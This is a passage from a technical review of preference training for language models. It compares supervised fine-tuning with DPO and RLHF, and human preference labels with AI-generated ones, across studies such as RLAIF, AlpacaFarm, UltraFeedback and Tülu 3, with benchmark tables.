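For most base models, AI feedback raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on GPT-3.5's answers. Llama 7B was the main exception. But SFT alone on GPT-4's answers matched or beat AI feedback on every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the labels, the preference stage added little or nothing. The same pattern held with Claude in GPT-4's place.

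The usual comparison is between a model fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's demonstrations and the same model after further training on GPT-4's preference labels. This changes two things at once, because the second model gets both a preference stage and its first access to GPT-4's judgement. Suppose GPT-3.5's answer to a question about what not to mix with bleach leaves out vinegar. GPT-4's labels would push the model towards answers that mention it, and researchers would credit the preference stage with the improvement, even though a GPT-4 demonstration would probably have included vinegar in the first place.

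The choice of judge complicates the result. GPT-4 labelled the training pairs and also scored the finished models, which should have favoured AI feedback. But a GPT-4 judge may also give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, which would favour a model trained to imitate GPT-4. The Claude runs do not resolve this, because Claude wrote the demonstrations, labelled the pairs and judged the results.

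To explain the finding, Sharma and colleagues simulated a problem with 100 possible answers. A strong teacher's answers ranked around the 80th percentile and a weak student's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher gave a higher average reward than learning from accurate labels on the student's own answers, because labels can only favour the better of the available answers and the student had hardly ever produced one as good as the teacher's. This explains the runs in which GPT-3.5 and the student wrote the pairs, but not the runs in which GPT-4 wrote one answer in every pair. In those, the labels presumably favoured GPT-4's answer most of the time, so they carried little more information than a demonstration would have.

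The strength of the base model also mattered. With GPT-4's labels, Mistral 7B reached a win rate of about 70% whether the paired answers came from its own fine-tuned version or from Llama's. Llama 7B's win rate was between 45% and 48% with either set.

Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their conclusion to human labels. People find comparing answers easier than writing them, so contractors' demonstrations may be worse than the answers the same contractors would choose, which leaves room for human comparisons to improve on them. A strong model has less trouble writing a good answer, and comparing two answers can even take more compute than writing one because the model has more text to read. This difference also limits how far the InstructGPT result applies to current practice. A developer who can fine-tune on a strong model's answers starts from a better baseline than OpenAI's contractors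 could provide, so human labels may add less.

### Evidence that fine-tuning changes more than style

LIMA's finding that more data did not improve quality has not held up on other measures. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples and scored them on standard tests with objective answers. Performance followed a power law, with each doubling of the data improving results by a roughly constant proportion. The models also became better at using new knowledge in questions that take several steps. They call the hypothesis an oversimplification at best. The two studies measured different things, and ChatGPT's rating of helpfulness can level off after a few thousand examples while the number of correct answers continues to rise.

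*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports how different kinds of fine-tuning data changed benchmark scores. The team fine-tuned an earlier model on 100,000 reasoning examples, then repeated the run, each time adding up to 100,000 examples of another kind. Adding verified solutions from the SYNTHETIC-2 dataset raised the score on the MATH benchmark from 74.6 to 82.0. Adding examples with precise instructions raised the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys requirements such as a word limit, from 35.7 to 70.4. The IFEval gain could be a matter of format, but the gain in mathematics is harder to describe that way. The final SFT set for the reasoning models had about 2.3 million examples, over two thousand times as many as LIMA's.

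Style alone can affect whether an answer is right. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the part of post-training that only changes the style of answers, then adds that part to a base model. In one example, opening its answer with "To find" led the model to work through a problem in steps instead of giving a quick wrong answer.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) proposes measuring the length of the shortest program that, given the model, reaches a certain level of performance on a task. In tests on SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B, the post-trained models needed much shorter programs to reach the same strong performance. Under this definition, an ability can be present in the base model and still take a lot of work to bring out, so the rising curves reported by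 Raghavendra and colleagues do not refute the hypothesis.

Preference training, like SFT, raises the question of whether it adds new behaviour or brings out what the model already has. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that both SFT and reinforcement learning can do either. Good enough demonstrations can teach a model something it would not have produced otherwise, while reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for diverging from the reference model may only amplify existing behaviour.

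### What imitation leaves out

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does not directly show a model which of its own likely answers are bad. Suppose an SFT model refuses to answer a harmless question about bleach one time in five. Another demonstration of a good answer reduces those refusals only indirectly, whereas a preference pair that includes one of them labels it as the worse answer.

A preference pair can also be useful when its better answer is not worth imitating. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports training two 8B models, Qwen3-8B and Tülu3-8B, on answers from a weaker 4B model. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers made both models worse, while preference training on the same data improved them. Both methods used the same training settings, which may suit preference training better than supervised fine-tuning, so some of the decline may be due to poorly chosen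 settings.

The Olmo team had the same difficulty while building a strong model. More SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B, another open model, lowered their SFT model's performance. They then paired each of those answers with one from the tiny Qwen3 0.6B, always marked the larger model's answer as better, and trained with DPO, which improved performance. This gain is hard to attribute to a weak SFT baseline, because the team had first tried imitating the same strong answers, which is close to the control that Sharma and colleagues' work suggests is needed.

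### Gains from a preference stage on recent open models

The table shows how many points scores changed when developers added DPO to an SFT model. The Tülu figures come from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which used pairs of answers from two small Qwen models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 1.5 billion. The Olmo models are the "Think" versions, which write out their reasoning before answering.

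| Type of task (benchmark) | Tülu 3 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) | +23.9 | +6.7 | +9.5 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | +7.3 | −2.0 | −3.3 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | +11.4 | −2.0 | +0.3 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | not reported | +5.1 | +4.5 |
| Basic coding (HumanEval+) | +1.9 | +3.2 | +1.6 |
| Harder coding (LiveCodeBench) | not reported | +7.3 | +6.1 |
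| General knowledge (MMLU) | +3.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Safety tests | not reported | +1.9 | +0.5 |

Two of the three models gained the most on open-ended requests, which a judge model scores, and the third also gained a lot on them. Tülu gained more than Olmo on most of the tests they share, probably because it had more room to improve. Its SFT model scored 31 on MATH, compared with 94 and 96 for the two Olmo models. The Olmo models still gained four to seven points on the harder tests of mathematics and code. The preference stage barely improved their general knowledge and made them slightly worse at following precise instructions.

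The developers labelled the pairs behind these figures by assuming that the larger model's answer was better, without human annotators or a judge model. The table therefore measures what a preference stage can add to a strong SFT model, but not how much human judgement would add.

Other recent comparisons found smaller gains from preference data. In *Fixing It in Post* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B models were fine-tuned on three SFT datasets. DPO then raised their averages on two groups of general benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.8 points, though coding scores fell slightly in some runs. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), assessors found a large improvement over the original model after training on curated demonstrations alone. Adding preference pairs produced a further lead that was too small to be statistically conclusive.

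A preference stage can also make a model more reliable without greatly extending what it can do. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) tests models on formal reasoning problems that a program can check. The 4B model solved 7,213 problems at least once both before and after DPO. The DPO version alone solved another 25, and the SFT version alone solved 8. At 27B, DPO raised the share of verified correct answers by 4.6 percentage points but added only seven newly solved problems.

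Later training can undo the gain from DPO on open-ended requests. Olmo 3 32B scored 69.1 on AlpacaEval 2 after SFT and 78.6 after DPO, then fell to 74.2 after reinforcement learning that relied largely on checkable tasks. Extending the reinforcement learning produced Olmo 3.1, which scored 69.1 again, though its IFEval score rose to 93.8, ten points above the SFT model's.

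## Experiments that swap human labels for AI labels

The DPO gains on Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 came from pairs that no person had labelled. So preference training can work without human labels, but human labels on the same pairs might have worked better. Lee and colleagues at Google tested this by swapping human labels for AI labels, in work first released in 2023. Human raters liked the assistants trained on human labels and those trained on AI labels about equally.

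### How a language model labels a pair

The labeller was PaLM 2 L, a large Google model with instruction training but no reinforcement learning. To compare the two bleach answers, A (the useful answer) and B (the refusal), it would receive a prompt that explains the task, sometimes gives worked examples, shows the question with both answers, and ends with "Preferred Response=". The researchers took the probabilities the labeller assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescaled them to add up to one.

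The order of the answers affects the result. When the researchers swapped the order, PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first position. They therefore asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If A gets 0.80 when it comes first and 0.60 when it comes second, its label is 0.70. The reward model learns from this soft label with the loss

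$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p\,\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;(1-p)\,\log\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r_\phi(x,y_A) - r_\phi(x,y_B)$$

where $p$ is the label for A. With $p$ at 0.70, the loss is lowest when the scores are 0.85 apart, because the reward model then also predicts a 70% chance that A wins. A human choice of A counts as $p = 1$, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, however close the decision was.

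For summaries, the best prompt gave detailed rating instructions and asked the labeller to explain its reasoning before choosing the better summary. This raised agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 78.0%. For helpful dialogue, asking for an explanation raised agreement from 67.8% to 69.1%. For harmless dialogue, where the prompt asked which answer was more harmful, the best version included two worked examples and didn't ask for an explanation. It raised agreement from 69.4% to 72.1%.

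The model agreed with OpenAI's annotators on 78% of the summary pairs tested, and the annotators agreed with one another on an estimated 73–77%. Lee and colleagues measured the 78% only on pairs where the annotator had been confident, which are probably easier to judge, so it may not show that the model does as well as a person.

Small differences in labelling can affect the finished model. Human raters preferred summaries from a model trained on the best prompt's labels over those from a model trained on the simplest prompt's labels 59% of the time. This result comes from one pair of models, so it is only weak evidence of how sensitive the results are to the prompt.

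### Results on summaries and dialogue

The training data was OpenAI's 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and two Anthropic datasets with over 40,000 comparisons each, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The assistant was PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller model than the labeller. The team trained it with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. Three people then judged each set of outputs. The table shows how often they preferred the first model named. The figures in brackets are estimates for answers of equal length.

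| Comparison | Summarization | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against SFT | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human labels against SFT | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

Before correcting for length, none of the differences between AI and human labels is statistically significant. Training on either kind of label lengthened summaries from an average of 132 characters to just over 160, and raters often favour longer text. Correcting for length removes more than half of the gain from preference training on summaries, but the two kinds of labels still perform about equally well.

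The training labels came from earlier OpenAI and Anthropic projects, so Google's raters were not judging models trained on their own choices. The team relied partly on a language model's judgments to pick the final version of each model from four candidates, which could have favoured the AI labels.

Reward models trained on human labels predicted held-out human choices more accurately than those trained on AI labels, with 79.3% accuracy against 74.2% on summaries and 76.0% against 67.8% on helpful dialogue. The resulting assistants were nevertheless equally popular. Meta's finding that GPT-4 agreed with its annotators less often than its own reward models did is therefore weak evidence that an assistant trained on GPT-4's labels would have been worse.

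The model trained on AI labels did score higher on harmlessness. Raters judged 88% of its answers harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels and 64% for the SFT model. Correcting for length slightly widened the gap between the AI-label and human-label models. The AI labeller may have judged harm more consistently than Anthropic's crowdworkers did, but the experiment did not test this. The harmless rate also ignores false refusals. A model that declined every request would score 100%, so the result does not show that AI labels produced better judgement about what to refuse.

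### Small labellers and direct scoring

Sharma and colleagues found that the apparent benefit of AI feedback can come from bringing a stronger model into training. Lee and colleagues tested whether AI feedback still helps without a stronger model by using PaLM 2 XS, which is the same size as the assistant, to label the summaries. It was a much worse labeller than the larger model they also used. Its labels matched human preferences on only 62.7% of pairs, and for 56% of pairs it chose the summary in the same position after the order was swapped. Raters still preferred the resulting model to the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model 68% of the time, close to the 71% achieved with the larger model's labels.

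The team also tried removing the reward model. In this method, direct RLAIF, the labeller rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The score is an average weighted by the labeller's probabilities:

$$s(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

An answer's score is the average of the labeller's possible ratings, weighted by the probability it gives each one, so an even split between 7 and 8 scores 7.5. The researchers rescaled these scores to lie between −1 and 1 and used them as the reward. With PaLM 2 XS as the labeller, raters preferred the resulting summaries to the SFT model's 74% of the time, and to those from the model trained with a reward model based on PaLM 2 XS's labels 60% of the time. Direct scoring avoids a problem with reward models, which can become less accurate as the assistant's answers change.

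On helpful dialogue, the labeller and the assistant started as exactly the same model, and direct scoring still produced a 66% win rate over that starting point. The scoring used no stronger model and no new human labels. This supports the idea that preference training can bring out better behaviour that a model is already capable of, as long as the labeller can recognize it.

### AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators

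Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used AI labels in *AlpacaFarm* so that researchers could compare training methods cheaply before paying for human data. They built 13 simulated annotators from several OpenAI models and prompts, and reversed 25% of the training labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. They then trained a LLaMA 7B model with each of several methods, once on simulated labels and once on crowdworkers' labels for answers to the same 10,000 instructions.

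The two procedures ranked the methods in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was 0.94 without finished models such as GPT-4, which the team evaluated but did not train. AI labels therefore worked well for choosing a training method, but two sets of labels can rank methods identically and still produce assistants of different quality.

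A smaller test compared the quality of the assistants directly. Crowdworkers judged each model against Davinci003, the OpenAI model that LIMA's evaluation also used.

| Training | Win rate, judged by people |
|---|---|
| PPO on human labels | 55% |
| PPO on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| SFT only | 44% |
| PPO on the noisy simulated labels | 43% |

Human labels added 11 points to the SFT model's win rate, and GPT-4's labels added 6. The 5-point difference is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real but imprecisely measured. Human labels may have had an advantage here that they did not have in Google's experiment, because the same pool of crowdworkers labelled the training pairs and judged the results. These crowdworkers preferred longer answers, for example, and PPO more than doubled the average length.

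GPT-4 labelled more consistently than the crowdworkers did. A new GPT-4 label differed from the majority of three others about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for a crowdworker's label. GPT-4 agreed with the crowdworkers' majority 65% of the time, about as often as another crowdworker did (66%). Consistency clearly helped the simulated labels, since the noisy version produced no gain over SFT. But other crowdworkers still judged the model trained on crowdworkers' labels to be better than the one trained on GPT-4's.

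Ivison and colleagues later used two AlpacaFarm datasets to train a stronger model, Tülu 2 13B, with DPO. Its average benchmark score was 56.8 after SFT alone, 56.2 after training on the human-labelled pairs, and 56.9 after training on the GPT-4-labelled pairs. The GPT-4 set raised the instruction-following score by 2.1 points and the human set raised it by 0.3, but both slightly lowered the coding and safety scores. This is an imperfect label swap because the GPT-4 set is twice as large. A more basic problem is that neither set raised the average by more than 0.1 points. If a model can learn little from a set of pairs, changing the labels will make little difference. The benchmarks could detect a gain, since some other datasets in the same study did raise the average.

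### Newer labellers, still with small assistants

Label-swap experiments from 2025 and 2026 use stronger labellers but still train small models. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o relabel Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset and OpenAI's Reddit summaries. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with DPO on each set of labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the results with the SFT model, so the judge came from a different company than the labeller.

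| Labels | Win rate over SFT, dialogue | Win rate over SFT, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Cleaned human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The paper's main comparison, between GPT-4o's labels and cleaned human labels, suggests a clear human advantage on dialogue. The researchers cleaned the human labels by training a reward model on them and reversing every label that conflicted with its predictions, which was 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. They did not clean GPT-4o's labels this way for the comparison. Against the original human labels, GPT-4o was 1.8 points behind on dialogue and 0.2 behind on summaries, and with about 4,000 test prompts per task, even the larger gap could be chance. On dialogue, cleaning the labels made more difference than the choice between people and GPT-4o. Training on either GPT-4o's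 labels or the original human ones left the dialogue model close to 50%, the score that would mean no improvement.

Replacing human labels with AI labels changes the training data only on pairs where the two disagree. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) reports a supplementary test on such pairs, in which training on the preferences implied by AI scores gave better results than training on the human choices. An AI label that disagrees with a human label is therefore not always wrong.

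In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (October 2026), Driss, Frick and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash relabel 155,577 pairs from Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. A reward model trained on 45,000 human labels predicted held-out preferences better than one trained on 110,000 of Gemini's labels. Most of the reward models were built from a model with half a billion parameters, and the researchers did not use any of them to train an assistant. In Google's experiment, human labels had a similar advantage in prediction, but it disappeared when raters judged the assistants.

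### Equal budgets and mixed labels

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human-labelled and synthetic data bought on the same budget. They priced a human-labelled pair at $1.30 and a fully synthetic pair, for which one model wrote the prompt and answers and another labelled them, at one to two cents. For helpfulness, $1,000 paid for 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset, using SFT and then DPO, and a separate judge model scored the results.

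Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget up to $1,000, and most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars. Results with human data kept improving as the dataset grew. At $13,000, human data passed the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never caught up on summaries. The assumed price of human data may be too high, since AlpacaFarm paid crowdworkers about 30 cents per pair and Lee and colleagues estimated 67 cents. At 30 cents, the largest human dataset would have cost $3,000, still several times what it cost to get close to the best synthetic result.

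These results compare whole datasets, because the prompts and answers changed along with the labels. Before DPO, each model was also trained to imitate the preferred answers in its dataset. The human-labelled summaries came from OpenAI models from 2020, while a much newer model wrote the synthetic ones. Much of the synthetic data's advantage on summaries could therefore come from better answers to imitate, regardless of who labelled them.

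Simple mixtures of human and AI labels have generally not outperformed the better source alone, even though people and models make different mistakes. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both kinds of label for the summarization task, and the resulting assistant beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone in the same test. Driss and colleagues found that adding 110,000 Gemini labels to 45,000 human ones did not improve the reward model. Banerjee and colleagues split a $13,000 budget between the two sources in several proportions, and in nearly every case the mixture did worse than the better source by itself.

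A likely reason is that the AI labels contain systematic errors, and many labels with the same bias can outweigh a smaller number without it. Two methods from 2026 try to correct for this. Driss and colleagues learned a weight for each training pair, using a small set of high-quality examples as the target, and the weighted mixture then beat human labels alone. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* uses a small number of human labels to correct the bias in a large number of AI labels. In some of its experiments, however, a strong language model replaces the human annotators, so those runs do not test the correction against real human judgement.

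### Hard, specialist and contested questions

Liu and colleagues conclude in their 2026 survey that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarization and dialogue, and they note that many systems still keep some human supervision. The evidence comes mostly from small models and from requests that an ordinary reader can judge, such as comparing two summaries of a Reddit post with the whole post available. Even on these tasks, failing to find a difference between human and AI labels is weaker evidence of a match than showing that any difference must be small.

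Choosing between two answers about a drug interaction or a contract clause takes knowledge that may not be in the prompt. Lee and colleagues advise extreme caution in fields such as medicine, law and employment, and argue that trained human experts should remain the standard there. Their experiment used no expert labels, so this advice is based on their judgement of the risk rather than on their results. Human labels are not necessarily better than a model's in these fields, because a crowdworker's labels on medical questions may be less accurate than the model's. A useful test would have experts, crowdworkers and a language model label the same pairs of specialist answers, train an assistant on each set of labels, and have other experts judge the three assistants.

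People may disagree on contested questions without any of them being mistaken. In *TaP* (2025), three doctoral students labelled pairs of Chinese answers and agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time. Language models' labels matched the students' at a similar or higher rate, but labels from different models matched one another more than 90% of the time. Adding more AI labellers may therefore repeat one point of view instead of capturing the range of human opinion.

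Soft labels do not necessarily solve this. A label of 0.6 for an answer reflects the AI labeller's uncertainty, which may not match the share of people who would choose that answer. Lee and colleagues checked only whether the labeller's preferred answer matched the human choice, so their agreement rates cannot show whether six in ten people would choose an answer labelled 0.6.

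## Human-labelled and synthetic datasets compared in open training recipes

Experiments that swap the labels compare human and model judgements of the same pairs of answers, but developers of open models rarely face that choice. Most cannot afford annotators, so they pick from published preference datasets. In some, people chose between the answers. In synthetic datasets, models wrote the answers and usually labelled them too. When researchers train the same model on each dataset, the best synthetic sets generally give better results. However, they also differ from the human-labelled sets in size, prompts and quality of answers, and any of these could explain the better results.

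### How UltraFeedback turns a prompt into a pair

Most synthetic preference data follows a procedure that Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, developed with GPT-4 as the labeller.

1. **Choose prompts.** They took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, and others came from tests of truthfulness and collections of language tasks.
2. **Sample answers.** Four models, picked at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt. The pool ran from GPT-4 down to much weaker models such as Alpaca 7B. It included strong and weak members of the same model families, so that a family's style would not be a reliable sign of quality.
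3. **Rate the answers.** GPT-4 read the four answers together and gave each a score from 1 to 5 for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty (whether the answer admits uncertainty where it should) and helpfulness. It worked from a written description of each score and had to explain its ratings.
4. **Form pairs.** A common way to do this for DPO is to average the four ratings, take the answer with the highest average as the preferred one, and draw the rejected one at random from those with lower averages.

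These invented ratings for the bleach question show how the last two steps work:

| Answer | Instructions | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names ammonia and acids | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 |
| Names only ammonia | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.00 |
| Refuses | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Says vinegar is safe to add | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |

The first answer becomes the preferred one, and any of the other three may be drawn as the rejected one. Depending on the draw, the model learns from the pair to give complete answers, to answer harmless questions or to get its facts right. The pair doesn't record whether the preferred answer scored 0.75 or 2.75 points higher.

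Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices with those of three student annotators on 400 pairs. GPT-4's choices matched an individual student's 59.7% of the time, and the students agreed with one another 55–58% of the time. Ties counted as a separate option, so random guessing would have produced 33% agreement.

Training a 13B assistant with PPO then raised its average win rate against two OpenAI models from 52.9% to 69.7%. GPT-4 both labelled the data and judged these comparisons. On a subset of 266 comparisons, a majority vote of human judges gave the trained model a win rate of 64.3%, close to GPT-4's 67.3%.

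The researchers present this as a result of AI feedback, but they had also trained their main reward model on three datasets of human preferences. In another experiment, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback alone predicted human choices with 66.8% accuracy, averaged over four test sets, and adding the human data raised this to 71.0%. Nearly all of the improvement came on the three test sets that matched the added data. On the fourth, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, which were new to the model, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%.

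In October 2023, Hugging Face released Zephyr, a 7B assistant trained without new human labels. Its developers fine-tuned the Mistral 7B base model on conversations written by models, then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback. Zephyr showed early on that a small team could build a good chat assistant this way. However, it was not compared with a version trained on human labels, so it is unclear whether those would have done better.

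### Fourteen datasets on one 13B model

Ivison and colleagues made that comparison by training the same SFT model, Tülu 2 13B, with DPO on each of 14 datasets. They scored the resulting models on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The table gives the overall average and the scores for three categories for seven of the datasets.

| Dataset | Type | Pairs | Factual knowledge | Truthfulness | Instruction following | Overall |
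|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | | | 55.4 | 56.6 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Human | 20,465 | 55.4 | 58.5 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| HelpSteer | Human | 9,270 | 55.2 | 60.3 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF | Human | 158,530 | 54.7 | 65.6 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| StackExchange | Web votes | 500,000 | 55.7 | 67.4 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| Orca Pairs | Synthetic | 12,859 | 55.5 | 57.9 | 46.2 | 57.2 |
| Nectar | Synthetic | 180,099 | 55.3 | 68.2 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
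| UltraFeedback | Synthetic | 60,908 | 55.3 | 69.3 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

UltraFeedback raised the overall average by 4.2 points, compared with 1.3 for the best human-labelled set, HH-RLHF, which contains Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. The largest gains were in truthfulness (up to 12.7 points) and instruction following (up to 8.6). After training on any of the 14 datasets, the model's score on a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge stayed within a point of the SFT model's.

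The truthfulness test was TruthfulQA, whose questions are also in the original UltraFeedback. The main comparison used a cleaned version from the company Argilla that omits these questions. Ivison and colleagues also trained a separate model on only those questions, and its truthfulness score fell slightly, so leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the gain.

Ivison and colleagues conclude that synthetic datasets generally do better than human-labelled ones, but this result depends heavily on UltraFeedback and Nectar. The other three synthetic sets, including AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 labels, averaged between 56.9 and 57.2, below the human-labelled HelpSteer and HH-RLHF, so whether a dataset is synthetic is a poor predictor of how useful it will be.

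Chatbot Arena's overall score is also misleadingly low, because training on its labels, which are votes by visitors to a website, badly damaged the model's safety scores. The votes still carried a lot of information about what makes an answer useful. Averaged over the other five categories, the 2023 Arena data scored 52.2, compared with 49.8 for the SFT model, 51.1 for HH-RLHF, 52.5 for Nectar and 54.8 for UltraFeedback. On instruction following, it came close to UltraFeedback with a third as many pairs.

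Size does not explain UltraFeedback's lead. When the researchers cut the larger sets to 60,908 pairs, HH-RLHF scored 57.8, Nectar 58.4 and UltraFeedback still 61.0. But Nectar's lead over HH-RLHF shrank from 1.1 points to 0.6.

Differences between the answers may explain more. Cui and colleagues report that answers average 95 tokens in the helpful part of HH-RLHF and 305 in UltraFeedback. A model trained on HH-RLHF mostly learns to choose between short answers, which prepares it poorly for writing long ones. Two of the three instruction-following benchmarks also use GPT-4, which labelled UltraFeedback, as the judge. The judge may therefore favour the kinds of answers that the labeller rated highly, but this could not explain the gain in truthfulness, which separately trained classifiers scored.

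The training settings are another possible source of bias. Ivison and colleagues tried several settings on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, found that the ones Zephyr's developers had recommended worked best, and used them for all 14 datasets. This makes the comparison between HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback fairer than the others, because a dataset of 9,000 pairs may need different settings from one of 500,000.

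One of their explanations is that averaging separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness tends to work better than asking labellers for one overall score. HelpSteer, whose human annotators rated separate qualities, did as well as HH-RLHF with a seventeenth of the pairs. UltraFeedback has both kinds of rating for the same answers, and training on the separate ratings gave an average score of 61.0, compared with 60.3 for the overall ratings. Splitting up the question may not account for the whole difference, because GPT-4 was given all four answers together when it rated the separate qualities but only one at a time when it gave the overall ratings.

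### Tülu 3's new answers to old prompts

The Allen Institute for AI built its next open models on a larger synthetic dataset. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) kept UltraFeedback's procedure and its four ratings but replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o as the judge and used newer models to write the answers. For some prompts, one of the answers came from the SFT model they were about to train. They also made about 20,000 pairs without a judge, by having GPT-4o rewrite a prompt to relax one requirement, such as a word limit. The response to the rewritten prompt broke the original requirement, so it became the rejected answer to the original prompt.

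The final mixtures had 271,409 pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B model. Models trained on these mixtures beat models trained on UltraFeedback by 1.8 points at 8B and 3.3 points at 70B. At 8B the mixture also beat HelpSteer2, a human-labelled successor to HelpSteer. Lambert and colleagues suspect that the gap was wider at 70B because most of UltraFeedback's answers came from models weaker than the one they were training.

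The Tülu 3 mixtures had two advantages besides their newer answers and labels. First, they were far larger, and the team's own tests showed that more distinct prompts raised scores. Forming extra pairs from the same prompts did not help, even when it increased UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000. Second, the team had tried many mixtures and picked those that scored best on its development benchmarks, whereas UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 had not been selected for those benchmarks.

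A small test of learning rates compared the final 70B mixture with an earlier one that included UltraFeedback. It shows that a dataset ranking can be fragile.

| Learning rate | Earlier mixture | Final mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | 72.7 | 71.1 |
| 0.0000002 | 71.2 | 74.4 |

The earlier mixture scored 1.6 points higher than the final one at the higher rate, but 3.2 points lower at the lower rate. A researcher who had tried only the higher rate would have picked the wrong dataset. Chance also affected the scores. Three 70B SFT runs that differed only in their random seed had averages from 70.0 to 72.6, though the five 8B runs stayed within 0.3 points of one another.

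The Tülu 3 team also compared datasets that had the same prompts but different answers and labels. They took the prompts from HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and MultiPref, another dataset with human annotations, generated new answers with their own procedure, and had GPT-4o label them. DPO on each regenerated dataset gave better results than DPO on the original.

The prompts stayed the same, so they cannot explain the improvement, but the answers and the labels changed together, so their effects cannot be separated. Suppose HelpSteer2 had two mediocre answers to the bleach question, and an annotator correctly chose the better one. A new pair containing an excellent answer from a 2024 model may teach the assistant more, even if GPT-4o judges no better than the annotator did.

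UltraFeedback is a partial control. Its original labels came from a model, so replacing people with AI cannot explain its improvement. Better answers, a better judge or both must have caused it, and the same changes probably explain some of the improvement on the human-labelled datasets. To measure how much the human labels mattered, the team would have needed two more versions of HelpSteer2, one with GPT-4o's labels on the old answers and one with human labels on the new answers.

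### Five datasets on eight models

A larger study, *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), tested whether these results carry over to other models. It trained eight SFT models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets and scored them on 14 benchmarks. Only HelpSteer2, of the five datasets, consisted entirely of human-labelled pairs. The table shows the overall averages for two of the models.

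| Dataset | Approximate size | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| HelpSteer2 | 11,000 | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 55,000 | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,000 | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| ORPO mix | 44,000 | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| Tülu 3 | 273,000 | 54.0 | 59.6 |

The ORPO mix combines highly rated pairs from several public datasets. Code-Preference-Pairs pairs working programs with copies that contain deliberate bugs.

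Tülu 3's dataset gave the best average of the five on all eight models, with gains of 1.3 to 4.3 points over SFT. HelpSteer2's results ranged from 0.4 points below SFT to 1.7 above. This is good evidence that Tülu 3's data is useful beyond the models it was made for, but much weaker evidence that human labels are worse, because HelpSteer2 had several disadvantages unrelated to who labelled it.

The most obvious difference is the amount of training. Djuhera and colleagues trained the Llama and Qwen models for one pass over each dataset, with 128 pairs per update, which comes to about 2,100 updates on Tülu 3's data but only 83 on HelpSteer2. Both models also used Tülu 3's demonstrations for SFT and its settings for DPO. They changed only the dataset, as an ablation should, but the settings they kept constant suited Tülu 3's data best.

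HelpSteer2's pairs also gave a weaker signal. A language model rated 35% of the prompts as average or worse, often because they were vague, and many pairs contained answers of nearly equal quality. Djuhera and colleagues turned the human ratings into pairs by averaging them, a method they call simplistic. The ratings include one for verbosity, which Ivison and colleagues left out when they averaged the original HelpSteer ratings.

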